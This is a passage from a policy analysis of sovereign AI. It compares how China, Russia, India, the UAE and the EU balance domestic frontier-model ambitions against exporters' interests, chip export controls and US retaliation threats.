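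The H200 gave companies a much stronger reason to object. In December 2025, President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the best chip they could previously buy legally, and no Chinese chip matched it for training models. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that Chinese firms ordered about 2 million for 2026, worth more than $54 billion. In January 2026, Chinese officials limited purchases to special circumstances, in language so severe that one person briefed on it considered it a ban for now.

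The government made exceptions later that month, approving some purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Officials had also discussed requiring companies to buy a set number of domestic chips with each H200, which would have compensated domestic chip designers for the added competition. But few H200s seem to have arrived. In July, Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that Beijing had been withholding permission in order to protect domestic chipmakers, and now planned to allow small purchases because of a shortage.

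By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost about three times as much as a year earlier. The high price suggests that companies did not share the government's view of domestic chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allowed.

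Like the losing side in Solingen's account of Germany before 1914, these platform companies had money and a clear interest but no control over the officials who decided. The comparison is imperfect because the companies lost on chips but kept their protection from foreign models, which may have made the chip policy easier for them to bear.

### What Beijing chose and what Washington forced

China's plans for self-reliance predate the export controls but had achieved little in AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Huang campaigned against the controls and has an interest in blaming them for Nvidia's losses. Even if his figure is somewhat high, Chinese AI developers had evidently ignored 16 years of official encouragement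 to use domestic technology when a better foreign chip was available.

The United States cut Huawei off from the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2019 and began restricting AI chip sales to all of China in 2022. Chinese developers that could no longer rely on Nvidia had a reason to help domestic suppliers improve. Huawei gained customers it would have struggled to win on quality, but the same controls denied it the machines it needed to make enough chips for them all.

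When the United States eased its controls on the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out, which suggests that Chinese policy was not only a response to American restrictions. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, a fall of about 530,000. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong that November would have more than made up for that fall. By then the Chinese government was restricting purchases of the H200 more tightly than the American government was.

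The decision also depended on American policy. Washington had blocked Nvidia's sales, partly allowed them and changed the terms several times, so Chinese officials had to assume that it would change them again. They may also have wanted a bargaining chip in trade talks. Both reasons are compatible with protecting Huawei, so it's impossible to tell from the evidence which motive mattered most.

Official plans suggest that the controls made an existing goal more urgent. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina collection that the 2021 five-year plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The 2026 plan emphasises security much more. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The plan is also China's first major national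 policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), though it commits the government only to exploring ways to develop it.

In November 2026 the balance shifted back towards Washington. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* gives an estimate that these rented chips supplied roughly 30% of the developers' computing power. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate of 24% by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that smuggled chips supplied another 22%. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that foreign data centres would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China.

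Start-ups suffered most. Z.ai fell behind schedule with its next model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Larger companies have their own data centres, and smaller rivals may now have to rent from them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the loss of computing power "sets everyone back in China", though Tencent is probably less affected than Moonshot.

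The platform companies then began shifting toward domestic chips, as Beijing had been urging. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it backs, while Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. These companies therefore have a growing stake in domestic chips, and may press less hard for American chips than they did in December 2025 if Washington relaxes its rules again.

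Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet domestic demand. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei hardware. If that succeeds, it will show that Chinese chips can train a model near the frontier, but Huawei may still be unable to make enough of them to meet demand.

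China's pursuit of frontier AI was therefore a domestic choice, while much of the companies' cooperation with the chip policy came from American pressure. Evidence is lacking on ordinary exporters, such as makers of clothes or furniture, who paid the tariffs. They may have complained privately, and public criticism is not always possible. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that an online essay by the investor Bob Chen about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely in November before it disappeared. Exporters' silence is even weaker evidence of consent in China than in South Korea.

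### Russia: the will without the means

Russia's government has wanted domestic AI for years. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Two years later he approved a national AI strategy that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had helped to write. The state owns a majority of Sberbank, so the government was taking advice from a company that it controlled and that stood to gain from the policy. In 2023 Sberbank released the chatbot GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex released the YandexGPT family of models.

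Russia's political conditions resemble Solingen's inward-looking type. The government relies on the army, security agencies and state companies, and the country mainly exports oil, gas and other raw materials. An oil exporter has little to lose if Russia favours domestic AI. The threat of retaliation for doing so became much weaker after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Western governments had already imposed sanctions for other reasons.

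But the sanctions also cut off the supply of chips Russia needed to build a frontier model. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, and TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia has no domestic equivalent of Huawei in AI chips. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, admitted in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace. Traders have brought in some Nvidia chips through other countries, but smuggling thousands of identical chips for one training run is slow and expensive.

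Russian companies were well behind even before the war. In late 2021 Yandex owned the country's three fastest supercomputers, which had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. In a few months of 2026, when China was short of chips, several Chinese internet companies each received more than twice as many H200s, a much newer chip.

Singh and Sengupta's planning model helps to explain why determination can't make up for this shortage. Singh and Sengupta measure a country's control over its AI models on a scale from 0 to 1:

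M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C,

with 1 as the maximum. Here *x* is spending on models, *a* is how productively the country uses the money, *D* is its control of data and *C* is its control of computing power. The last term multiplies data by computing power, and *θ* sets how much that combination adds. In an invented example, direct spending contributes 0.4, *θ* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.8. With strong computing power (*C* = 0.9), the country scores 0.76. With very little (*C* = 0.1), it scores 0.44, and having more data hardly helps. The formula describes a plausible relationship that Singh and Sengupta did not estimate from evidence, but it fits Russia's position well.

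Russian developers have partly replaced American technology with Chinese technology. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025, starting from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Sber trained GigaChat Ultra, released later that year, from scratch. GigaChat Ultra has about 700 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Russia has so few chips that it would have great difficulty catching up.

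The war also weakened the people most likely to argue for openness. Yandex's parent company was registered in the Netherlands and listed in New York. In 2024 it sold its Russian business to Russian investors, kept some operations abroad and renamed itself Nebius. Nebius now rents out Nvidia chips to Western customers, but the Yandex business in Russia can't legally buy them. The Russian government estimated that about 100,000 IT workers left the country in 2022. Many of the people who would have argued for using foreign chips, as China's platform companies did without success, have left Russia.

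Russia therefore belongs on the pursuit step more because of its leaders' aims than because of its results. Judged only by its models, it would belong on the hedging step, and a study that counted only successful models would wrongly record it as a case of restraint. Aims matter more for a theory of what governments want, and the aims of Russia's leaders fit Solingen's expectations.

### India: a modest programme and a large export industry

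India's outsourcing companies should be among the strongest opponents of a break with foreign technology. Firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys write software and run computer systems for clients abroad, above all in the United States. India exported about $200 billion of technology services in the 2024 financial year. But its nationalist government, led by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, has promoted a "self-reliant India" since 2020. The companies' interests conflict with the government's nationalism, much as similar interests conflict in the hybrid coalitions that Solingen describes.

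The government's main programme is small enough to avoid a conflict between them. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The five-year total is about 0.6% of one year's technology service exports. About 44% of the money was for computing power, 19% for a centre to develop models and another 19% for start-ups. Private data-centre companies supply the chips, mostly from Nvidia, and the state pays part of the rent for approved users.

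In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large model for Indian languages. It gave the company access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Running continuously, they would provide about 18 million GPU hours, more than the 10 million or so used for Apertus. This support was substantial by the standards of smaller countries, but it was not meant to produce a model that matched the best American ones. One of Sarvam's first models that year was built on an open model from the French company Mistral.

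Who gained from the IndiaAI Mission is clearer than who pressed for it. Start-ups received computing time, data-centre companies gained customers and the IT ministry acquired a larger budget. Politicians also had national pride to consider. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience in Delhi that a small Indian team had no hope of competing with OpenAI in training the largest models. In January 2025, within days of the excitement over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian models. Most of the companies that benefited had already been asking for support, so the timing suggests that foreign success prompted the decision to build a large model.

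The outsourcing industry was calm but divided over whether India should build its own models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, argued in 2024 that India should leave large models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using AI. Tech Mahindra, another large exporter, took up Altman's challenge and built a model for Hindi and its dialects. Neither had much reason to fight the government, because the mission didn't require any company to use an Indian model and didn't stop foreign suppliers from selling. Exporters could ignore the mission if it failed.

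A national language model also gives outsourcing companies little protection from a cutoff. An American bank that hires an Indian firm often decides which AI tools the firm may use, and the work is mostly in English. A model designed for Tamil or Marathi would therefore replace only a small share of what these companies could lose. A second foreign supplier, or an open-weight model that their clients accept, would protect them much better.

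India had an early warning that it could lose access to foreign technology when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy in July 2025. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court. Soon afterwards ministers began promoting office software from Zoho, an Indian company. Like SoftBank in Japan, Zoho is an exporter that can gain from a preference for domestic technology. The government had approved the AI mission more than a year before the Nayara dispute and more than two years before India lost access to two American models in June 2026, so neither event explains why the mission began.

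Singh and Sengupta consider India strong in data, computing plans and attention to local languages but weaker in models. They warn that India could pay for the components of sovereign AI and still be unable to control how its models behave after later updates. They recommend staying open to foreign technology while keeping sensitive systems at home. Both work for Accenture, a consultancy with a very large workforce in India. They write in a personal capacity, but their advice is close to what the outsourcing industry would want.

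India is therefore hedging, as one might expect of a government that needs support from both nationalists and technology exporters. A simpler explanation is that India is poor, and the mission may have cost as much as the finance ministry would accept. The programme's design is better evidence of exporters' influence than its size, because a nationalist government short of money could have protected Indian developers cheaply by restricting foreign models, and India did not.

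### The United Arab Emirates: the ruler as investor

The United Arab Emirates spends heavily on domestic AI, although its trade is about twice its GDP. The ratio is that high partly because the country exports oil and partly because Dubai re-exports goods from elsewhere. If the ratio measured exporters' political power, the Emirates should be one of the most cautious countries in the world about building its own AI.

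The UAE's rulers don't depend on exporters for their positions. The ruling families control the government, and oil pays for most of it. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and most private-sector workers are foreigners who can't vote. The Federal National Council, half of which is elected, can advise the government but can't remove it. Solingen assumes that leaders need the support of firms, workers and voters, which is much less true in the UAE than in South Korea or India.

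G42, the country's leading AI company, belongs to the same small circle. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. He also chairs MGX, the state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI and in data centres abroad. He can therefore represent a developer, a security agency and an investor at once, so the three can agree without lobbying or logrolling. In most countries, each would have to lobby the government separately.

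The Emirati state has paid for several models of its own, but they were made with foreign technology. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was one of the largest open models in the world. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. G42 helped develop Jais, an Arabic model trained on hardware from the American company Cerebras, and later K2 Think, which started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

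Since releasing Falcon 180B, the United Arab Emirates has shifted its ambitions towards data centres. Its main Falcon releases of late 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Falcon 180B, while its plans for computing power grew. In May 2025 G42 and American partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of electricity, with OpenAI as a major user. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* presents Falcon as an example of specialising in language and culture instead of trying to own the whole AI stack. On this evidence, the Emirates is pursuing the frontier more clearly in infrastructure than in models.

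The UAE's dependence on American chips gave Washington considerable influence. G42 had close links to Chinese companies, including Huawei, but under American pressure it began removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Singh and Sengupta describe the Emirati government's plan to run its public services on a sovereign cloud from Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company.

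Taiwan and South Korea had also given way to American pressure, but Washington wanted them to stop their nuclear programmes. It asked Abu Dhabi only to change suppliers and then sold it more chips, so the Emirates' rulers could comply and still get the AI industry they wanted.

The rulers' own motives can explain both the spending and the concession, without an exporter lobby. They had money to invest, expected oil income to decline eventually and wanted influence with Washington. Traders in Dubai probably benefited from good relations with the United States, but there is no sign that they had to lobby for them.

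### The four states compared with the theory

The table sets out what Solingen's theory would lead one to expect in each country if it carried over to AI unchanged.

| State | Whose support matters most | Expected policy | Actual policy | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Party, state firms, military, and exporters that grew with state help | Unclear: trade favours restraint, closed technology markets favour pursuit | Pursuit | Partial: tariffs on exporters did not change the policy |
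| Russia | Military, security agencies, state firms and energy exporters | Pursuit | Pursuit in aim, with weak results | Good on aims, silent on means |
| India | Nationalists and technology exporters | Something in between | Hedging | Good, but low income could also explain it |
| United Arab Emirates | Ruling families with oil income | Restraint by trade ratio, unclear by coalition | Pursuit, mainly of infrastructure | Poor by trade ratio |

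Three of these four states pursue frontier AI, compared with two of the four trade-dependent states in Asia. A difference of one country is not evidence of a general pattern, especially since the labels for Russia and the Emirates are doubtful.

A state doesn't have to be authoritarian to pursue frontier AI. The three pursuers in this section are authoritarian and India is a democracy, but South Korea, Japan and France are democracies that pursue it too. Regime type does seem to affect how a government treats those who lose from its policy. South Korea's science ministry reshaped its frontier project to avoid criticism, whereas China's government told some of its most valuable companies to cancel orders and left them short of computing power.

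China is also the best evidence against the version of the theory in which retaliation alone restores restraint. The Chinese government became more committed to its policy after the American tariffs and again after the chip controls. A large home market helped Chinese companies survive this pressure. The Emirati company G42, which had no domestic chip supplier to fall back on, gave up its Chinese partners within months. The threat of losing technology therefore seems to work best on a government that can't replace it and can keep most of what it wants by giving in.

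## What firms lobby for and what voters say: the European record

Chinese and Emirati companies settle most of their AI disputes with their governments in private. Companies in the European Union argue more openly, because a law takes years and has to go through three institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts it. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, then amend it and have to agree on one text. At each stage, companies have a reason to write down what they want.

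In 2023, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, then Europe's best-known developers of large models, cited European independence as a reason to regulate AI less. By 2025 other companies were asking governments to buy European. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would require public bodies to buy European for a small part of their computing.

### Reading the lobbying records

The EU's transparency register lists organisations that lobby in Brussels and estimates what each spends on lobbying in a year. Commissioners and senior officials also publish their meetings. But the spending figure covers every subject an organisation lobbies on, and meeting entries usually give little more than the topic. The EU's records cover lobbying in national capitals even less well, and a company that persuades a minister in Paris or Berlin to take up its case in the Council may leave almost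 no trace in them.

Firms state their demands in consultation replies, which researchers can compare with the law that follows. In July 2025 CCIA Europe (2025), a technology association, sent the Commission 12 recommendations for its planned law on cloud computing and AI. Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity* names Amazon, Google and Meta among the association's members. The first recommendation was to speed up permits for data centres, and the draft law included zones with faster permits. American companies therefore got something they had requested in a draft they later attacked. But their request may have made little difference, because 87% of the data-centre operators who answered the consultation complained about permits.

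The European Commission's summary of the same consultation can't show what exporters wanted as a group, because the Commission did not separate them from companies that sell at home. *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) counts 436 replies and over 100 private meetings with companies, academics and campaigners. A third of the replies came from individual EU citizens. Only 66 companies completed the questionnaire, and the Commission sorted them into overlapping groups such as AI developers, cloud users and data-centre operators.

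Open letters show which companies will support a demand in public, but companies give up almost nothing by signing. They may also sign the same letter for different reasons. An aircraft maker might want to protect its secrets, while a cloud company might want customers.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, barely covered large models when it was published in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament added duties for the companies that develop them. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's version would harm Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Its organisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it.

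Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral two months earlier. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was older and had close ties to German industry. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers that included Bosch, SAP and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Both argued that strict rules would burden young European companies more than their rich American competitors.

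Their governments took up the argument. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalty at first for breaking them. The Parliament's negotiators and consumer groups objected. An association of small software companies also objected, because its members, who build on other firms' models, didn't want to take on legal duties that the developers had avoided.

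The December 2023 compromise on the EU AI Act required all developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. It relaxed some documentation rules for open models and added safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that few if any European models had reached. European developers had failed to keep binding rules out of the law, but the heaviest rules fell mainly on American companies.

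Nobody in this dispute seriously asked for a preference for European suppliers. Exporters and AI developers were on the same side, and they had no reason to fear American retaliation, since lighter rules would have suited American developers too. The episode therefore shows that a young company can quickly win the support of two large governments, but not whether exporters would restrain such a company.

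In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and began selling Mistral's models, which angered members of parliament who had heard Mistral argue for European independence. Later that year Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, while Mistral kept growing. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. ASML exports nearly everything it makes, so Mistral, France's leading developer, now has a big exporter among its owners, as Japan's Noetra does.

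### EuroStack and the call to buy European

In March 2025 nearly 100 companies and associations asked the European Commission for "EuroStack", a European supply of chips, cloud services, software and AI. They wanted public bodies to be required to buy a share of their technology from European-led suppliers, and they wanted a fund to invest in infrastructure. The signatories included Airbus, the software maker Dassault Systèmes, the French cloud company OVHcloud and the Swiss email provider Proton. American technology associations opposed the idea as protectionist and expensive.

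Unlike the cloud companies, Airbus did not stand to gain guaranteed customers, and it could lose a lot in a trade dispute because it sells aircraft to American airlines. But it is not a typical exporter, since it also makes military equipment and holds designs that foreign governments would like to see. Later in 2025 it was preparing a tender, worth more than €50 million, to move sensitive systems to a European cloud, so it was evidently willing to spend money on the independence it had asked for.

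Politicians took up much of the programme of EuroStack's supporters, but passed no law dedicated to it. The European Parliament passed a resolution calling for an ambitious cloud and AI law with the votes of the centre-right, Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens, according to heise online's *Digital liberation*. National governments were more cautious. In December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services and mentioned foreign laws as a risk for "highly critical use cases", according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

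### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission published its proposal on 3 June 2026. It attributed Europe's dependence to a market in which European cloud providers' share had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and had not recovered. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than 70%. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and its proposal sets four levels of sovereignty for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

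The conditions below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The expected shares come from *Cloud*, an article on a German technology site, and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

| Level | Main conditions | Open to American-owned providers? | Expected share of government data or services |
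|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with data kept there | Yes | 70% |
| 2 | Outside audit, with safeguards against foreign access, shutdown and sanctions | Yes, if the auditor accepts the safeguards | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the home country | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, without foreign interference | In effect, no | 1% |

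Every public body would have to buy at least level 1. Member states would identify activities that matter for public order, and those would need a higher level. Purchasers would also have to give some credit to bids that add value in Europe. American companies could still compete for about 90% of government data.

The levels apply to cloud services, so they favour companies that host AI more than companies that develop it. A European provider could probably run a foreign open-weight model at level 3 if it blocked any remote features that might disrupt the service. The criteria leave out hardware, so they affect Nvidia even less. A ministry could therefore buy a service rated highly sovereign that ran a Chinese model on American chips.

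#### Supporters and opponents

In the consultation before the proposal, European companies and associations mostly wanted sovereignty requirements and "Buy EU" rules, while global companies warned against protectionism. The European Commission reported that 77% of public authorities answering the questionnaire supported a sovereignty and resilience criterion for cloud services, compared with 45% of companies and 23% of business associations and trade unions. Seventy percent of the associations and unions wanted the EU to deal with the risks by cooperating with foreign governments.

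Under Solingen's theory, organised business would be expected to prefer cooperation. But the groups were small, with only 13 public authorities and perhaps 30 associations. The published percentages for the associations fit a group of about that size, which would mean 7 supported the criterion and 21 supported cooperation. Some of the associations probably represent American companies. Respondents could also choose both answers, so supporting cooperation did not mean opposing sovereignty.

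After the draft was published, Eurosmart (2026), which represents Europe's cybersecurity industry, welcomed it and singled out purchasing rules that promote European added value. EUDCA (2026), the data-centre operators' association, also welcomed the draft but stressed Europe's need for computing capacity. Faster permits would help its members whether their tenants were European or American.

American and other foreign companies led the opposition. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) called the proposal protectionist. The software industry's BSA (2026) supported its aims but objected to several of its main provisions. CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026) brought together groups representing Australian, British, Canadian, Japanese and American companies with business in Europe.

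AmCham EU's *Tech Sovereignty Package* comes closest to the argument expected from exporters. It warns that manufacturers, banks, hospitals and retailers all need access to advanced technology from an open market. But AmCham EU lobbies for American companies in Europe, so its warning doesn't show that European manufacturers agree.

Some European cloud companies were also unhappy. Their association, CISPE, warned that most independent providers could not meet the conditions, according to Lauwereys (2026) in *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*. The Commission had estimated that 226 European providers could reach level 3 if they chose to. Both sides have reasons to skew their estimates, since CISPE wants easier terms for its members and the Commission needs to show that buyers would have a choice.

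#### How the proposal became milder

The Commission's earlier plan had a single standard of sovereignty, with exemptions for particular cases. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected the supporting analysis twice. In its second negative opinion, the Board said officials had overestimated the benefits of the measures and had not shown that they were proportionate. The Commission replaced the single standard with four levels and said explicitly that foreign providers could qualify for the first two. It also dropped a numerical estimate of the market share European providers would gain. The Board approved the new version in May 2026.

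Judging by the documents, an internal dispute over costs did more than lobbying to keep most of the market open. American companies also lobbied during those months, for example at an October 2025 round table between the Commission and the American Chamber of Commerce. Their arguments may have influenced officials who later credited the Board.

The Commission could also weaken the opposition by recognising friendly countries at level 3. It discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and Britain before it published the proposal. If it recognised Japan or Britain, companies from those countries would have less reason to campaign alongside American ones.

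#### The law in December 2026

The proposal is not yet law. On 11 November the Parliament's two lead negotiators, a Spanish conservative and a Dutch Green, presented a draft report that would make it stricter. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says they want common European assessments to prevent "sovereignty washing", in which a provider gets a sovereign label without offering real independence. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also stop member states from deciding which sectors need which level.

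Their most important amendment for domestic politics would require private companies in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health care to assess whether their most critical activities needed level 2, 3 or 4. Until now these companies could treat the law as a matter for the public sector. Under the amendment some of them would have to pay to comply, which gives them a good reason to start lobbying in 2027.

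National governments have not agreed on a position. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that after telecoms ministers met in early December, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, welcomed constructive progress and a shared wish to reduce dependence while keeping the single market open. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adopting the act.

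### Siemens, Mistral and the frontier

The cloud proposal also makes frontier AI one of its "grand challenges" and would give selected frontier projects access to public computing power. But the Commission's leaders have become less keen on building frontier models. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, argued that Europe should focus less on competing with American and Chinese frontier models and more on using AI in industry. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it.

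Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, one of Germany's largest exporters. He is the clearest European example of someone from the export sector arguing for restraint, and the head of the Commission took a similar position. But Snabe's reason was that Europe could earn more by using AI in factories. He did not make the argument that Solingen's theory would predict, that a European model would endanger Siemens's sales in the United States. Siemens also sells industrial AI, so his advice favored that part of its business too.

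Developers still have influence. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, contributed to EU leaders' first long discussion of AI, at a summit in Dublin (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). The EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven very large data centres, which the Commission first presented in 2025 as places to train frontier models. European countries have also agreed to set up a joint frontier model laboratory, due to open in the second quarter of 2027, with more than €1 billion from public and private sources (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). The laboratory's funding is less than a third of what South Korea's government alone plans to put into its frontier project. The EU as a whole is hedging, although France is doing more.

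### American threats and European exporters

American officials have threatened Europe over its digital rules several times, which makes the EU a better case than South Korea or Japan for studying retaliation. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told European ministers that Washington could lower tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. European steelmakers have almost nothing to do with regulating technology companies, but the offer gave them a reason to want softer digital rules.

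The Office of the United States Trade Representative made a more specific threat on 16 December, after the Commission had fined Elon Musk's social network X. In a post on X, it complained about "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. It also named nine European companies that benefit from an open American market: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. Neowin's *US warns EU of retaliatory action over "discriminatory" tech policies* reproduces part of the post.

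The office warned that Washington could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services if the EU persisted. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that officials were considering an investigation under Section 301, the trade law the United States used against China in 2018. Washington also said it would treat other countries that copied the EU the same way. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU's technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed.

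The threat concerned fines, taxes and regulation. It did not mention public money for European models, and the Commission had not yet published its cloud proposal. The threat suggests that laws excluding American companies carry a real risk of retaliation, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of publicly funding a European model.

Washington's choice of companies doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, because it threatened a developer, Mistral, as well as exporters. It also named SAP, which sells sovereign cloud services, and Capgemini, which part-owns a French company that offers Microsoft's cloud under local control. At least three of the nine companies could gain from European sovereignty rules. Threatening them may make supporters of such rules more cautious, even without pressure from carmakers or steel companies.

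It is unclear whether any of the nine then asked for softer rules because of the threat. Several European exporters had already asked for them. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, and the heads of Siemens and SAP wanted the EU to revise it. They complained that the rules were complex and burdened innovation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay some of the Act's obligations. By then it faced pressure for softer rules from both the United States and European companies, so the proposal alone doesn't show which of them influenced it.

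Exporters' views on sovereignty rules would be more revealing, since those rules could also protect them from a cutoff. The published objections to the cloud proposal come mostly from technology vendors and foreign companies, with far fewer from large European exporters. The exporters may have complained privately or see little to fear from a proposal that leaves most of the market to American companies.

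The Commission published its proposal anyway, six months after the threat. The threat could still have contributed to the milder design, since officials introduced the four levels before the end of April 2026 and may have had Washington in mind. If the Parliament's stricter version is adopted in 2027, that would be good evidence that the threat failed.

### Foreign companies that sell sovereignty

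American companies have responded to European demands for sovereignty by lobbying against the strictest rules and selling products that they say will meet the milder ones. Nvidia has the least to lose from these demands because it sells chips for sovereign AI projects. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence, and he repeated the message across Europe in 2025. In August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year. It also owns shares in Mistral, whose computing service runs on Nvidia chips.

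*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares a map of Nvidia's sovereign AI projects around the world, taken from an investor presentation, with a 1942 map by the oil company Esso. Esso presented oil as the key to victory in war, and Nvidia presents national AI as something countries must produce for themselves. In the 20th century, Middle Eastern governments signed concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights over large areas. The governments remained sovereign in law, but the companies controlled production. Yew and colleagues fear that governments that buy sovereign AI will similarly let the seller define what sovereignty means.

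As they acknowledge, the comparison has limits. Oil companies came to extract a local resource, whereas AI companies bring their product with them. An oilfield is also fixed in place, while a government can switch cloud providers, though doing so is expensive. They recommend measuring how much technology the seller actually transfers, which would be a good test of Stanford HAI's warning that such offers often deepen dependence.

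American cloud companies have a harder job than Nvidia because they must show that the American government can't reach the data or switch off the service. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with local managers and staff. Microsoft and Google offer similar services, some of them through French partners. But American law can require American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French consent.

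The value of these products could depend on level 2 of the Commission's proposal, which requires a foreign-owned provider to show that it has prevented its home government from seeing customers' data or disrupting the service. If auditors accept separate subsidiaries and encryption as proof, American companies can compete for another fifth of government data. Few may pass if auditors ask what would happen after a direct order from the US government. Mondaq's lawyers think the best-prepared companies could reach level 2 and perhaps level 3.

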